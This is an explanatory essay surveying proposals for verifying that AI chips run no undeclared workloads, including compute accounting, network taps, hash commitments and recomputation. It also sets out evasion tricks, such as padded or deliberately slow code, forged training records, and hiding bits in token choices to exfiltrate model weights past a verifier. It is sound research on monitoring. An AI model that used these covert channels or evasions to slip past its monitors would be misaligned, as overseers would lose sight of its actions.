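# Verifying that AI accelerators run no undeclared workloads

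## The claim to be verified, and the machines it concerns

AI compute verification means trying to establish what the owner of a set of AI chips has been doing with them, for someone who has no reason to take the owner's word. It borrows from arms control and computer security. The field is young, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted only a handful of papers on the subject between 2023 and 2025. The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as the GPUs in large data centres.

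Suppose a data centre holds 1,000 accelerators. Its operator, which owns and runs them, declares that for one month they did nothing but answer prompts with a single approved model. A rival state, the verifier, wants to check this without trusting the operator or the chips. It can pick some of the declared jobs, rerun them and compare the answers. If every answer matches, the verifier has good evidence that the operator described those jobs truthfully, but almost none about whether the chips also ran jobs that the operator didn't declare.

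The case is hypothetical, since no agreement in force as of December 2026 appears to require verification of this kind. The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The two governments' announcements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise an exchange of views and a channel for incidents but do not mention checking chips. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side explained how that would work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Experts also disagree about whether states could verify each other through mechanisms in the hardware. Estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars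 to "total impossibility".

### What exactly the operator claims

To be checkable, the claim must specify a list of chips (by serial number, for example), a start and end time, and a declaration that lists the jobs, with enough detail about each job's model, code, inputs and outputs for someone to run it again. Let D be the set of declared jobs and J the set of jobs that actually ran on those chips in that period. Correctness means that the declared jobs ran as described, so D ⊆ J. Completeness means that no other jobs ran, so J ⊆ D. The verifier can check D item by item because the operator provides it, but no one provides J.

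All this depends on the verifier knowing which chips exist and where they are, which is a large assumption. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat locating chips as a separate policy goal and would pursue it by tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden facilities will be the first part of an agreement to fail. They cite a catalogue in which the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, traced 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to identified facilities.

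Koopmanschap and Barten are much more confident about chips that are already being monitored, partly because someone can cut the power if monitoring leaves doubts. Cutting the power would stop a violation, but it would not help an operator who wants to keep serving customers and prove that it is doing nothing else.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, offer the clearest map of how the different claims fit together. They split the verification of an AI agreement into four subgoals:

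- **1.A** The operator's declared uses of its chips are accurate. (The approved model really did produce those answers.)
- **1.B** The declared uses have the properties that the rules demand. (The model passed its safety tests, for example.)
- **2.A** Known clusters of chips have no undeclared uses.
- **2.B** No hidden clusters exist.

If all four hold, the operator cannot have broken the rules at the scale the agreement covers. If one is weak, a rational cheat goes there, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest of the four. (Roughly, because an operator could also cheat a little in several places at once. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold lower than the overall one to allow for this.)

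Showing that accelerators run no undeclared workloads is subgoal 2.A in Baker and colleagues' framework. The framework covers only "large-scale" use, meaning as much computation as thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. The opening case involves a thousand chips for one month, which falls below that threshold, so it requires stricter verification than the framework does. The data centre could have spent the entire month on undeclared work, and that alone would not have violated 2.A as they word it.

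Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wants a much stricter standard, under which evidence would identify every run of a model. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that totals, such as the amount of computation used for training, are not enough to show whether an operator is following rules on which models it runs and for what. Cankaya considers the hardest violation to catch to be the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, where the same weights would be on the same chips and only the prompts would differ.

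### Inside the data centre

Accelerators do two broad kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring the error and correcting the weights. When many chips train one model together, they must keep combining their corrections, known as gradients, which takes a great deal of communication. In inference, the weights stay fixed, and the chips run an input through the model (a forward pass) to produce the next token, a word or part of one. Text takes up far less data than gradients. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate with each other at full speed, while limiting the group's outside connection to a bandwidth that is enough for tokens but too low for gradients.

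A hidden job also needs somewhere to store its weights and data. An AI server has several such places, and their differences matter for almost every detection method.

| Place | What it usually holds | Rough size | When the power goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, inside the accelerator's cores | the numbers in use at this instant | tens of megabytes or more per accelerator | contents vanish |
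| Caches, on the same chip | recently used data | tens of megabytes or more per accelerator | contents vanish |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the chip in the same package | model weights and work in progress | tens to hundreds of gigabytes per accelerator | contents vanish |
| Host memory, attached to the server's ordinary processor | programs, queued data, overflow from HBM | often a terabyte or more per server | contents vanish |
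| Disks, today mostly flash drives | stored models, datasets, logs | terabytes per server and up | contents remain |

Fetching data from farther away takes longer. In the figures Cankaya collects, a server reads its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server's memory over a fast network takes 1,000 to 2,000. One of the fastest solid-state drives (storage with no moving parts) on record needs 3,000 or more. A verifier with a good enough clock might therefore be able to tell where an answer came from, although Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a network between AI servers.

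Cankaya distinguishes the frontend network, which carries prompts, answers, files and administrators' commands in and out, from the backend networks, which connect accelerators to each other and to storage. The backend carries far more data, mostly as tensors, large arrays of numbers that mean little by themselves. For inference, Cankaya would draw the boundary around pods of a few hundred accelerators, leave traffic inside each pod unmonitored, and put a network tap (a device that copies what passes along a link) on the frontend connection.

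Such a tap would see customers' private conversations, which no operator will show to a rival state. Hashes are the usual way out. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, changing one bit gives an unrelated string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share one. An operator who hands over the hash of a file today has therefore committed to that file. It can keep the contents to itself, but if the verifier asks for them next year, only the original will match. (If the contents are short or easy to guess, the operator has to mix in some random bytes first, or the verifier could try candidates until one fits.)

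In Cankaya's design, the verifier holds only hashes of the traffic. It later picks some at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed auditing system on the operator's premises. If the data are missing or do not match, the operator fails the check. The hashes commit the operator to a record, but they cannot show that the record is complete, because an operator who never logged a hidden job can still produce a valid commitment to the log of everything else.

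### Who is trying to deceive whom

Cankaya, like Scher and Thiergart, plans for opponents with the resources of a state. In Cankaya's version, the operator is a government acting together with all of its domestic companies. It writes or controls the software that the chips run, so a log from that software is weak evidence. The verifier can rely on attestation, a chip's signed statement about its own software, only as far as it trusts whoever made the chip and guards its keys. The operator can also build a copy of the monitoring equipment, practise against it in private, and then use only the methods that worked.

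Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras and inspections limit what the operator can do. These measures give the verifier some way of knowing who enters the building, which machines they touch and whether anyone has moved the cables on the verifier's devices. The rest of the design depends on this kind of physical security.

People could also reveal undeclared workloads. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary espionage among their six layers of verification. The value of these methods depends on how many people have to know about the hidden work. A frontier training project needs a large staff, but a few loyal engineers could run a small hidden job, so Baker and colleagues doubt that personnel-based methods work at small scale.

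The verifier is no more trustworthy than the operator. It too may be a state working with its companies, and it would want to steal the operator's weights, code and training data, so inspectors cannot be allowed to see everything. The two sides can also tolerate very different amounts of leakage. A slow leak of data that the operator smuggles out of its own servers may not harm the agreement, because it is too slow to support useful work. But Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from the auditing system, where the verifier's equipment handles the operator's secrets, could matter.

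Against opponents this capable one might expect to need perfect security everywhere. Cankaya thinks not, and borrows the reason from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell and their notion of a covert adversary: one who is willing to cheat but not to be caught at it. As Cankaya states the condition, such an adversary is deterred when

p × C > G

where p is the probability of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain from cheating. If exposure would cost a state twenty times what the hidden job is worth to it, anything above a 5% chance of detection is enough. The operator has to stay hidden every time, and the verifier needs to succeed once. Old evidence adds to the pressure, since the verifier can return to stored commitments years later with better software, and a cheat has to guess today what that software will notice.

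Nobody knows the values in the inequality. Since p cannot exceed 1, no amount of monitoring deters a state that expects to gain more than it would lose if exposed, and a state might well expect this if it believed a secret AI project would give it a decisive lead. C is also uncertain, because a hash mismatch may come from a hidden job, a bug in the auditing software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. An operator who can plausibly blame the equipment loses less when caught, but a verifier who treats every glitch as a breach will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how an investigation escalates until it ends in a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues outline such steps, from requests for clarification through closer inspection to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Neither work shows that rival states would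 accept the finding.

### A bound on hidden work

Most proposals aim to show that any hidden work stayed below some amount, not that the chips performed no undeclared operation at all. Part of the reason is physical. Power meters have margins of error that can conceal a small job, and Cankaya judges it much more achievable to keep covert channels leading out of a building below kilobits per second than to close them altogether. Another reason is the purpose of verification, since Cankaya's standard is that an evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

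How much undeclared computing a verifier can tolerate depends on the rule and the size of the fleet. The 1,000 accelerators in the example supply 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. A verifier who can account for all but 1% of them leaves room for 7,200 hidden chip-hours, equal to ten accelerators running all month. That hardly matters for a ban on frontier training runs. It might matter a great deal for a ban on using a capable model to plan cyberattacks, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous. A fixed percentage also becomes less safe as a country's stock of chips grows. One per cent of a million accelerators is 10,000, enough for a large-scale cluster, though they would be spread thinly across many sites and so better suited to inference than to training.

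Random sampling can bound the fraction of an operator's records that are false with relatively few checks. If a fraction f of the records is false, and every check of a false record exposes it, then n random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks without a failure give 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. But an undeclared job has no record to sample, so sampling can detect it only if it leaves a trace in something the operator did not choose to write down, such as the traffic through a tap.

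## Why a correct declared job does not rule out a hidden one

The data centre with 1,000 accelerators could spend a month only answering customers' prompts with the approved model. Or it could answer the same prompts with that model and, whenever demand drops, use some of its chips to train a second model that the operator never mentions. The operator would submit the same declaration in both cases, and every prompt, answer and line of code in it would be genuine. A check that uses only the declaration would therefore give the same result in both cases, however many jobs the verifier examines.

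The record of a declared job contains its input, model, code and output. To test correctness, the verifier checks whether running the code with the model on the input gives the recorded output. It can do this for any declared job, but an undeclared job has no such record to test.

A correct output doesn't show that the monitored chips ran the declared job, because the operator could have computed it earlier or on a machine in another country. This matters once the verifier starts counting chip time, since the operator could attribute hours to a job that never ran on those chips and use them for a hidden one.

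### What proofs of correctness certify

The simplest method is recomputation. Baker and colleagues propose a version for inference in which the verifier reruns randomly chosen prompts from the declaration on chips it trusts. Once the two sides have dealt with small numerical differences between runs, a match shows that the declared model gives the recorded answer to that prompt.

Repeating a whole training run would take about as much computing as the original, so Baker and colleagues propose that the operator keep a record with checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved along the way. The verifier picks neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeats only the training between them. The proposal takes two requirements for the record from earlier work by Choi and others. Repeating the steps must give the recorded weights, and there must be no practical way to produce such a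 record without doing the training.

Ruling out a forged training record is harder than repeating the steps in it. An operator could splice pieces of different training runs into one record. If the record has 1,000 intervals and only one contains a splice, checking 300 at random has only a 30% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore favour tests that take little compute and can be run on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. They also want the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, which makes it hard to prepare a forgery in advance. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences. Even a record that passes all of them shows only where one model came from, and would not include a second model trained that month on other chips.

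Both methods require the operator's weights and code to enter a machine that the verifier trusts. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes such proofs for training very large models. The developer first publishes hashes of its dataset, its starting weights and a description of the model. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, and network taps hash the messages between servers. When an auditor challenges a step, the developer reloads the weights, repeats the calculation and passes the values to a program that checks them against the hashes and generates the proof.

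The proof shows that the committed model, data and weights produced the committed intermediate results and the messages that the taps observed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Baker and colleagues had reported an overhead of roughly 500,000 times for zero-knowledge methods. The lower estimate is for a system that nobody has built, and its designers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

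The scheme includes network taps because a developer could otherwise invent consistent hashes for "phantom computations" that never took place. A hidden job is the reverse, a computation that took place but left no hashes. If it sent messages between servers, the taps might record traffic that no declared step explains, but that evidence would come from the taps, not the proof. A hidden job that stayed inside one server would send no such messages, so the taps would not record it.

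Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose replaying declared jobs in a separate facility and using taps on the data centre's outside connections to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared ones. They acknowledge that this does not directly prevent hidden work inside the building.

### Adding up the chip time

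A hidden job leaves no record, but it uses chip time. A verifier could try to account for electricity or stored data instead of chips, but Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has many other uses and that data take up very little space. Accelerators are fewer, larger and easier to count.

The idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which was about limits on large training runs. The paper proposed proving which runs had taken place as part of showing that no forbidden run had. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights held in their memory. An inspector would read the snapshots from randomly chosen chips, and the operator would have to match each snapshot to a training run it had reported.

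This kind of sampling draws from the chips rather than the operator's records, so it can detect a job that nobody reported. If hidden training took up 10% of all chip time, 30 snapshots from random chips at random moments would have a 96% chance of including it. The scheme works only if the chips record accurate snapshots, which is hard to ensure when a state that wants to cheat controls the hardware.

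Later versions rely less on what the chip reports. Baker and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for comparing the computing that a set of chips could supply with the uses that the operator can prove. As Scher and Thiergart put it, the operator argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The procedure has five steps.

1. The verifier counts the capacity by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they were on. Electricity meters on each server's supply could confirm the hours.
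2. The operator registers every job. For a training run, Scher and Thiergart want the checkpoints, data, settings and random seeds, in short everything that someone would need to repeat it. The operator commits to the register with a hash before it knows which entries the verifier will pick.
3. The verifier draws entries at random and recomputes them, or parts of them, in a data centre that both sides trust.
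4. It works out how much chip time each job needed.
5. It adds up those times, subtracts them from the capacity and asks whether the remainder is large enough for the job that the rules forbid.

Scher and Thiergart think an operator could start keeping a register within a year. They estimate that partial recomputation would take one to five years, largely because there is not yet a data centre that rival states both trust.

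### What the sample can reach

The formula already given for random checks comes from the chance of missing. One draw avoids the false fraction f with probability 1 − f, and k independent draws all avoid it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 1% and k = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To keep the chance at 95%, the verifier needs roughly 3/f draws, so if f is one tenth as large, it needs ten times as many draws.

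If the verifier notices only half of the forgeries it checks, 300 draws have a 78% chance of catching a 1% false fraction, down from 95% if it notices them all. Jobs also vary widely in size. One fake training run among 10,000 honest entries could account for a tenth of the fleet's time, and 300 random draws would find it only 3% of the time. The verifier can fix this by drawing chip-hours instead of jobs, so that a job with a thousand times the chip time is a thousand times as likely to be checked. Then f is the false share of the declared time, which the verifier needs to know to account for the fleet's use.

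But of the five steps, only the subtraction covers jobs that the operator left out of the register, and it gives a number of hours without showing what the chips did in them.

Suppose that the checked jobs explain 648,000 of the example fleet's 720,000 chip-hours. That leaves 72,000, as much as 100 chips supply in the whole month. If a hidden job ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 40% of the 10¹⁵ that Shavit lists for Nvidia's H100 chip, the operator could have performed

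72,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²³ operations

without declaring them. The sample adds a little to this. If 300 draws, weighted by chip time, turned up nothing false, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the declared time is false, which is another 6,480 chip-hours.

A month of hidden work, at 10²³ operations, is about a third of the 3.14 × 10²³ operations that Shavit gives for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. Models have grown a great deal since then. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of around 10²⁵ operations of cumulative training for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the hidden work would take about eight years to reach. For a rule against training runs of that size, a 10% remainder on this fleet is harmless. On a fleet of 100,000 chips, the same 10% would reach the threshold in a month.

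### Time gained from faster code

The fourth step, working out how much time each job needed, is the hardest to get right. Suppose the operator declares that a job took one chip 60 minutes. The verifier recomputes it, gets the right output and credits the operator with 60 minutes. But more efficient code would finish the same job in 40 minutes. If the operator ran that code, the chip had 20 minutes free for an undeclared job, and the declared output would still be correct.

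If the same were true of all 648,000 declared chip-hours, a third of them (216,000) would be free, in addition to the 72,000 the verifier knows about. The operator would have 288,000 chip-hours for hidden work, or 40% of the fleet's total, while the accounts showed only 10% as free.

Timing the declared code on the verifier's own chips catches an operator that overstates how long the code takes to run, but not one that submits slow code on purpose, because code written to take 60 minutes takes 60 minutes on the verifier's chips too. To detect deliberately slow code, the verifier has to know how fast the job could have run.

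Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that the operator worked efficiently:

chip-hours explained = operations the declared jobs require ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into operations the model needs. It never stays close to 100% for long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues cite values from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the code, with about 50% common in training. The verifier has to choose a figure, and a moderate error in it has large effects. The declared jobs in the table require 9.3 × 10²³ operations, which would take the example fleet 648,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation.

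| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Utilisation the operator achieves | Chip-hours the accounts leave unexplained | Chip-hours really free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| 40% | 50% | 72,000 | 201,600 |
| 50% | 40% | 201,600 | 72,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 201,600 | 201,600 |

If the verifier assumes 40% efficiency, an operator with better engineers gains 129,600 unrecorded chip-hours, but assuming 50% would put an honest operator with ordinary engineers under suspicion for the same number of hours. Baker and colleagues would base the figure on the best known results for similar jobs and on theoretical models of the chip, and they expect significant error bars to remain. They also suggest that the verifier help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. They acknowledge that between rival states this would amount to handing over technology.

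Training can also leave room for a hidden job because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that requires 10²⁵ operations in theory, while the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator that claimed to have repeated those calculations, but had enough memory to keep the results, could use a third of the claimed operations for something else.

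An operator can also choose jobs that look expensive and are cheap. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- The operator declares the same job, or nearly the same job, many times and runs it once. The verifier can search for duplicates and insist that they be rare.
- It submits code full of calculations that do not affect the output, and skips them. The verifier can have a compiler or an AI model look for dead code. Baker and colleagues think this is the hardest of the tricks to counter.
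- It builds a model whose answers a much cheaper calculation can predict. The verifier can demand the model's intermediate values as well as its answers.

An extreme case is "training" code that ignores its training data and copies finished weights from a file. An operator that already had the weights could declare months of training and use nearly all of that time for other work. Baker and colleagues would require training code to have the recognisable structure of training, with separate functions for the forward pass, the error and the correction. Since such code may be slow, the operator might also have to submit a second version that runs at the declared speed.

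An operator can also hide computing time by lying about which machine ran each job. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers, one twice as fast at job A and the other twice as fast at job B. If the operator claims to have run each job on the slower server for that job but actually used the faster one, the work takes half the declared time, and the other half is free for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would require operators to assign jobs efficiently, which honest operators have reason to do anyway.

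The checks on single jobs and the accounts depend on each other. Forging a training record may take a lot of computing, and Baker and colleagues rely on the accounts to leave the operator too little for it. But the accounts are accurate only if the jobs in them are real. An operator that got one large fake job past the checks would gain the computing time it needed to forge the next one.

### Requiring standard code

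The two sides could instead agree on the code. Scher and Thiergart describe an allow-list of approved programs. An international authority would certify a narrowly defined task, such as running Llama 70B on a particular type of server, and issue the exact program for it. A secure processor beside each chip would block everything else. If the authority's program is close to the fastest possible, a faster version would free little time for hidden work. Honest operators would have to give up their own improvements or wait for the authority to approve them.

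Without the blocking, an operator could declare the standard program and run a faster one. Rounding might reveal the substitution. Most AI calculations use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the last digit. Baker and colleagues recommend integer arithmetic for inference because it makes recomputation exact. This would make correctness easier to check, but it would also remove a clue about which program ran, because integer sums are the same in any order.

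The bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart propose keep a group of chips out of a large training run no matter how much chip time its declared jobs leave unused, but they don't stop the group from running a hidden model that fits on its own chips.

### Idle chips and idle parts of chips

Some of the 72,000 unexplained hours in the example would have innocent causes. Demand falls at night, jobs crash and chips break, and none of this produces an output that a verifier could recompute. Throughput also varies in normal operation. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day while it was training Llama 3. On the example fleet, 1 to 2% of the month is 7,200 to 14,400 chip-hours, so variation of this size could use up the whole margin of a verifier trying to account for 99% of the time.

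A busy chip can still have room for more work. Scher and Thiergart divide a language model's work into reading the prompt, where the bottleneck is arithmetic, and writing the answer, where it is fetching data from memory. Part of the chip's arithmetic hardware is idle during writing, so a hidden job that needed much arithmetic but little memory traffic might run alongside. An account in chip-hours would still show one chip fully occupied by a correct job that took a normal amount of time.

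The result is very different when counted in operations. At peak speed, the example fleet could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the month, and the declared jobs account for 36% of them. Most of the other 64% is surely unattainable, because memory and networks limit the chips' speed. Experiments are needed to find out how much of it a determined operator could recover, since the formulas can't be used to calculate this. Baker and colleagues propose physical measurements, such as the chip's power draw, to narrow the estimate.

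The verifier could also fill the spare capacity with challenges that a chip must stay busy to answer. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers challenges that would take up more than 95% of computation, leaving developers less than 5% for secretly generating material for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. If the example fleet met that standard, the ceiling on hidden work would fall from 72,000 chip-hours a month to 36,000. The operator would use more electricity and could no longer switch the spare chips to real work at short notice.

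## Arguments from information flow: what can enter, stay and leave

Accounting for chip time leaves some hours unexplained, and the chips may have done anything in them. The verifier can still limit what the operator gains from those hours. Suppose the example data centre uses them to train a secret model. The job needs data to start from, memory to hold its unfinished work, and a way to get the result to someone who wants it. The verifier can police all three without knowing what computations the chips performed.

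1. All the machines sit inside a boundary that only a few links cross. Taps on those links record hashes of everything that enters or leaves.
2. From time to time the verifier has the machines' memory and disks overwritten with random data, then checks that the machines can return it. This destroys whatever a hidden job had stored, except in the residue, the memory that a wipe cannot overwrite or check.
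3. The operator has to explain the outgoing traffic as the product of declared jobs, and the verifier recomputes a random sample of it.
4. A hidden result can therefore leave as output that recomputation does not predict, leave by a covert channel that the taps do not cover, or survive in the residue.

If the verifier can quantify each of these routes, their sum limits how much of a hidden job's result can get out or survive. This is weaker than completeness, because a hidden job may still have run.

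The taps are least useful against incoming data. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on information hidden in prompts, since customers may send any text or image, and a few megabytes of secret instructions could arrive that way. A second model's weights would be harder to bring in, because transferring hundreds of gigabytes leaves many hashes that the operator may have to explain. But a hidden job that uses the approved model, or the data from a declared training run, already has most of what it needs inside. The argument therefore depends mainly on what can stay in memory and what can leave.

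### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting what they call a Secure Gateway Device on the links between the data centre and the outside world. Internet traffic usually arrives encrypted, and a server at the edge of the facility decrypts it. The gateway would sit just behind that server and handle the traffic in readable form. (If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, it has to store the keys so that an auditing facility can decrypt the records later.)

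The verifier needs to know that the gateway misses nothing, and the operator needs to know that it leaks nothing. A device that both sides trust would meet both needs, but Cankaya and colleagues doubt that rival states could agree on one. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

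Their alternative is to let each side use processors it trusts and let the other side observe what those processors send, using passive optical splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light continues down each. It contains no logic that could misbehave, and Cankaya notes that an inspector can examine one under a microscope.

A packet leaving the data centre would go through these stages:

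1. Before the packet arrives, the two sides have already produced a supply of random numbers by a "coin flip". Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. Neither side can control the result.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the sender could have chosen freely, using the shared random numbers. Otherwise the operator could write a message in those fields. Through splitters, both sides can check that the warden used the right numbers.
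3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message.
4. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier along a separate fibre.
5. A splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy. The operator computes the same hash from its own records and confirms that nothing else went out. It also re-times the hashes, in case the verifier's processor is signalling through delays, and another splitter lets the verifier check that the re-timing left the hashes unchanged.

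Each hash has to cover enough text that the verifier cannot guess it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess any plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing around 100 packets together.

Storage looks affordable. If 100,000 accelerators each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each token is stored with about 200 bytes of formatting, the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Sensible packing would reduce the volume by orders of magnitude.

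Nobody has built the gateway, but its components exist, and similar network taps already record trading at stock exchanges. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while one link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. They point to faster wardens others have built, and expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

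### From a random hash to a recomputed answer

When the verifier challenges a stored hash, the operator first has to find the jobs behind it. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two prompts have produced answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator looks up both prompts and sends them, with the recorded answers, to a closed facility. If the facility reproduces the exact stream of 150 packets, its hash will match the stored one.

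Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work per challenge. Checking one hash for a whole month would require recomputing all of that month's work.

Cankaya's overview adds a design for the closed facility, which would contain three small clusters, perhaps no more than three server racks in all. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each trust a different one. The verifier's choice of hashes enters through a one-way link. Splitters feed the same data to all three clusters, and nothing comes out unless their results agree.

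The clusters need fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Cankaya proposes controlling each chip with a simple, trusted device. The device gives the chip the input but withholds the output that the operator claimed, then compares the chip's output with the claimed one. A compromised chip can't copy an output it never received, so it has to do the computation.

Even a disagreement between the clusters conveys information. If the verifier's cluster were programmed to fail whenever the operator's data had some interesting property, each failure would leak one bit. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate before investigating.

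### How many hidden bits a token can carry

In the checks described so far, the recomputed answer either matches or it doesn't. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a graded test. All traffic from the operator's machines passes through a verifier's "interlock", which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier periodically picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for the results of an undeclared job.

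The usual measure of how badly a prediction failed is surprise, in bits:

surprise = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the recomputation gave to the token actually sent. A token predicted with certainty has a surprise of 0 bits, and one predicted with probability ½ has a surprise of 1 bit. The model Qwen3-30B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so if the verifier had no idea which would come next, any of them would have a surprise of log₂ 151,936, or about 17.2 bits.

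Limiting an answer's total surprise also limits the size of any message hidden in it. Suppose the verifier rejects any answer of L tokens whose total surprise exceeds L × s bits, where s is the allowance per token. Every answer that passes then has a probability of at least 2^(−L×s). Because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, at most 2^(L×s) different answers can pass, and choosing one of them conveys at most L × s bits. With an allowance of 0.1 bits per token, a 500-token answer could hide at most 50 bits, about six characters of plain text.

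*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proves a bound of this kind for a different problem, in which an attacker has taken over a company's servers and smuggles out the model weights inside ordinary answers. The same mathematics applies when the operator does the smuggling.

For example, suppose a model has written "The sky is" and gives the next word these probabilities: "blue" 0.6, "grey" 0.3, "clear" 0.1. Language models normally pick from such a list at random. A verifier who knew only the probabilities would have to accept any of the three words, so the operator could spell out a message through the choice of word. The operator could send about 1.3 bits per such word, on average, without changing how often each word appears.

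But the random choice comes from software that generates its numbers from a starting value, the seed. Suppose the seed gives 0.42 for this position. The software adds up the probabilities in order and stops at the first word that takes the total above 0.42, which is "blue". A verifier with the same seed gets "blue" too. If the operator sent "grey", the check fails, so the word can carry no hidden bits. (The operator must not be free to choose the seed, or it could keep trying seeds until the answer happened to encode its message.)

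Now suppose the seed gives 0.5999. The answer is "blue" if the recomputation puts the probability of "blue" at 0.6000, but "grey" if rounding makes it 0.5998. Honest runs do differ like this, because the number of customers a chip is serving can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The verifier has to accept both words here, or it would accuse honest operators. If both are equally likely in honest runs, the operator can hide one bit in the choice between them.

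Most tokens are far from such a boundary. Rinberg and colleagues tested their method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-30B, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. At that rate, an attacker who could otherwise smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in a day's traffic would need more than 200 days.

A larger data centre sends far more text. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% into roughly 0.1 bits a token and apply it to 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each:

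200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a 1-terabyte model gets out in under three days. They consider this channel orders of magnitude larger than any other remaining channel through the gateway. The same calculation gives 200 kilobits a second for the example fleet of 1,000 accelerators. That is 65 gigabytes in a 30-day month, enough for a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

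These worst cases assume that every chip runs at full speed, that the operator can manipulate every answer, and that accomplices among the customers collect them all. But a chip that writes declared answers at full speed has little time for a hidden job. The operator could avoid this conflict by doing the hidden work one month and leaking the result the next, unless a wipe came in between.

### Recomputing without handing over the secrets

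The ICML paper gives three ways to run the check confidentially. In one, the operator recomputes the output on its own machines inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. The weights never reach the verifier's chips, and the verifier can make sure the machines get no outside help. In another, the verifier recomputes the output on its own machines inside an enclosure that the operator controls. The verifier can then trust the arithmetic, while the operator makes sure its secrets stay inside.

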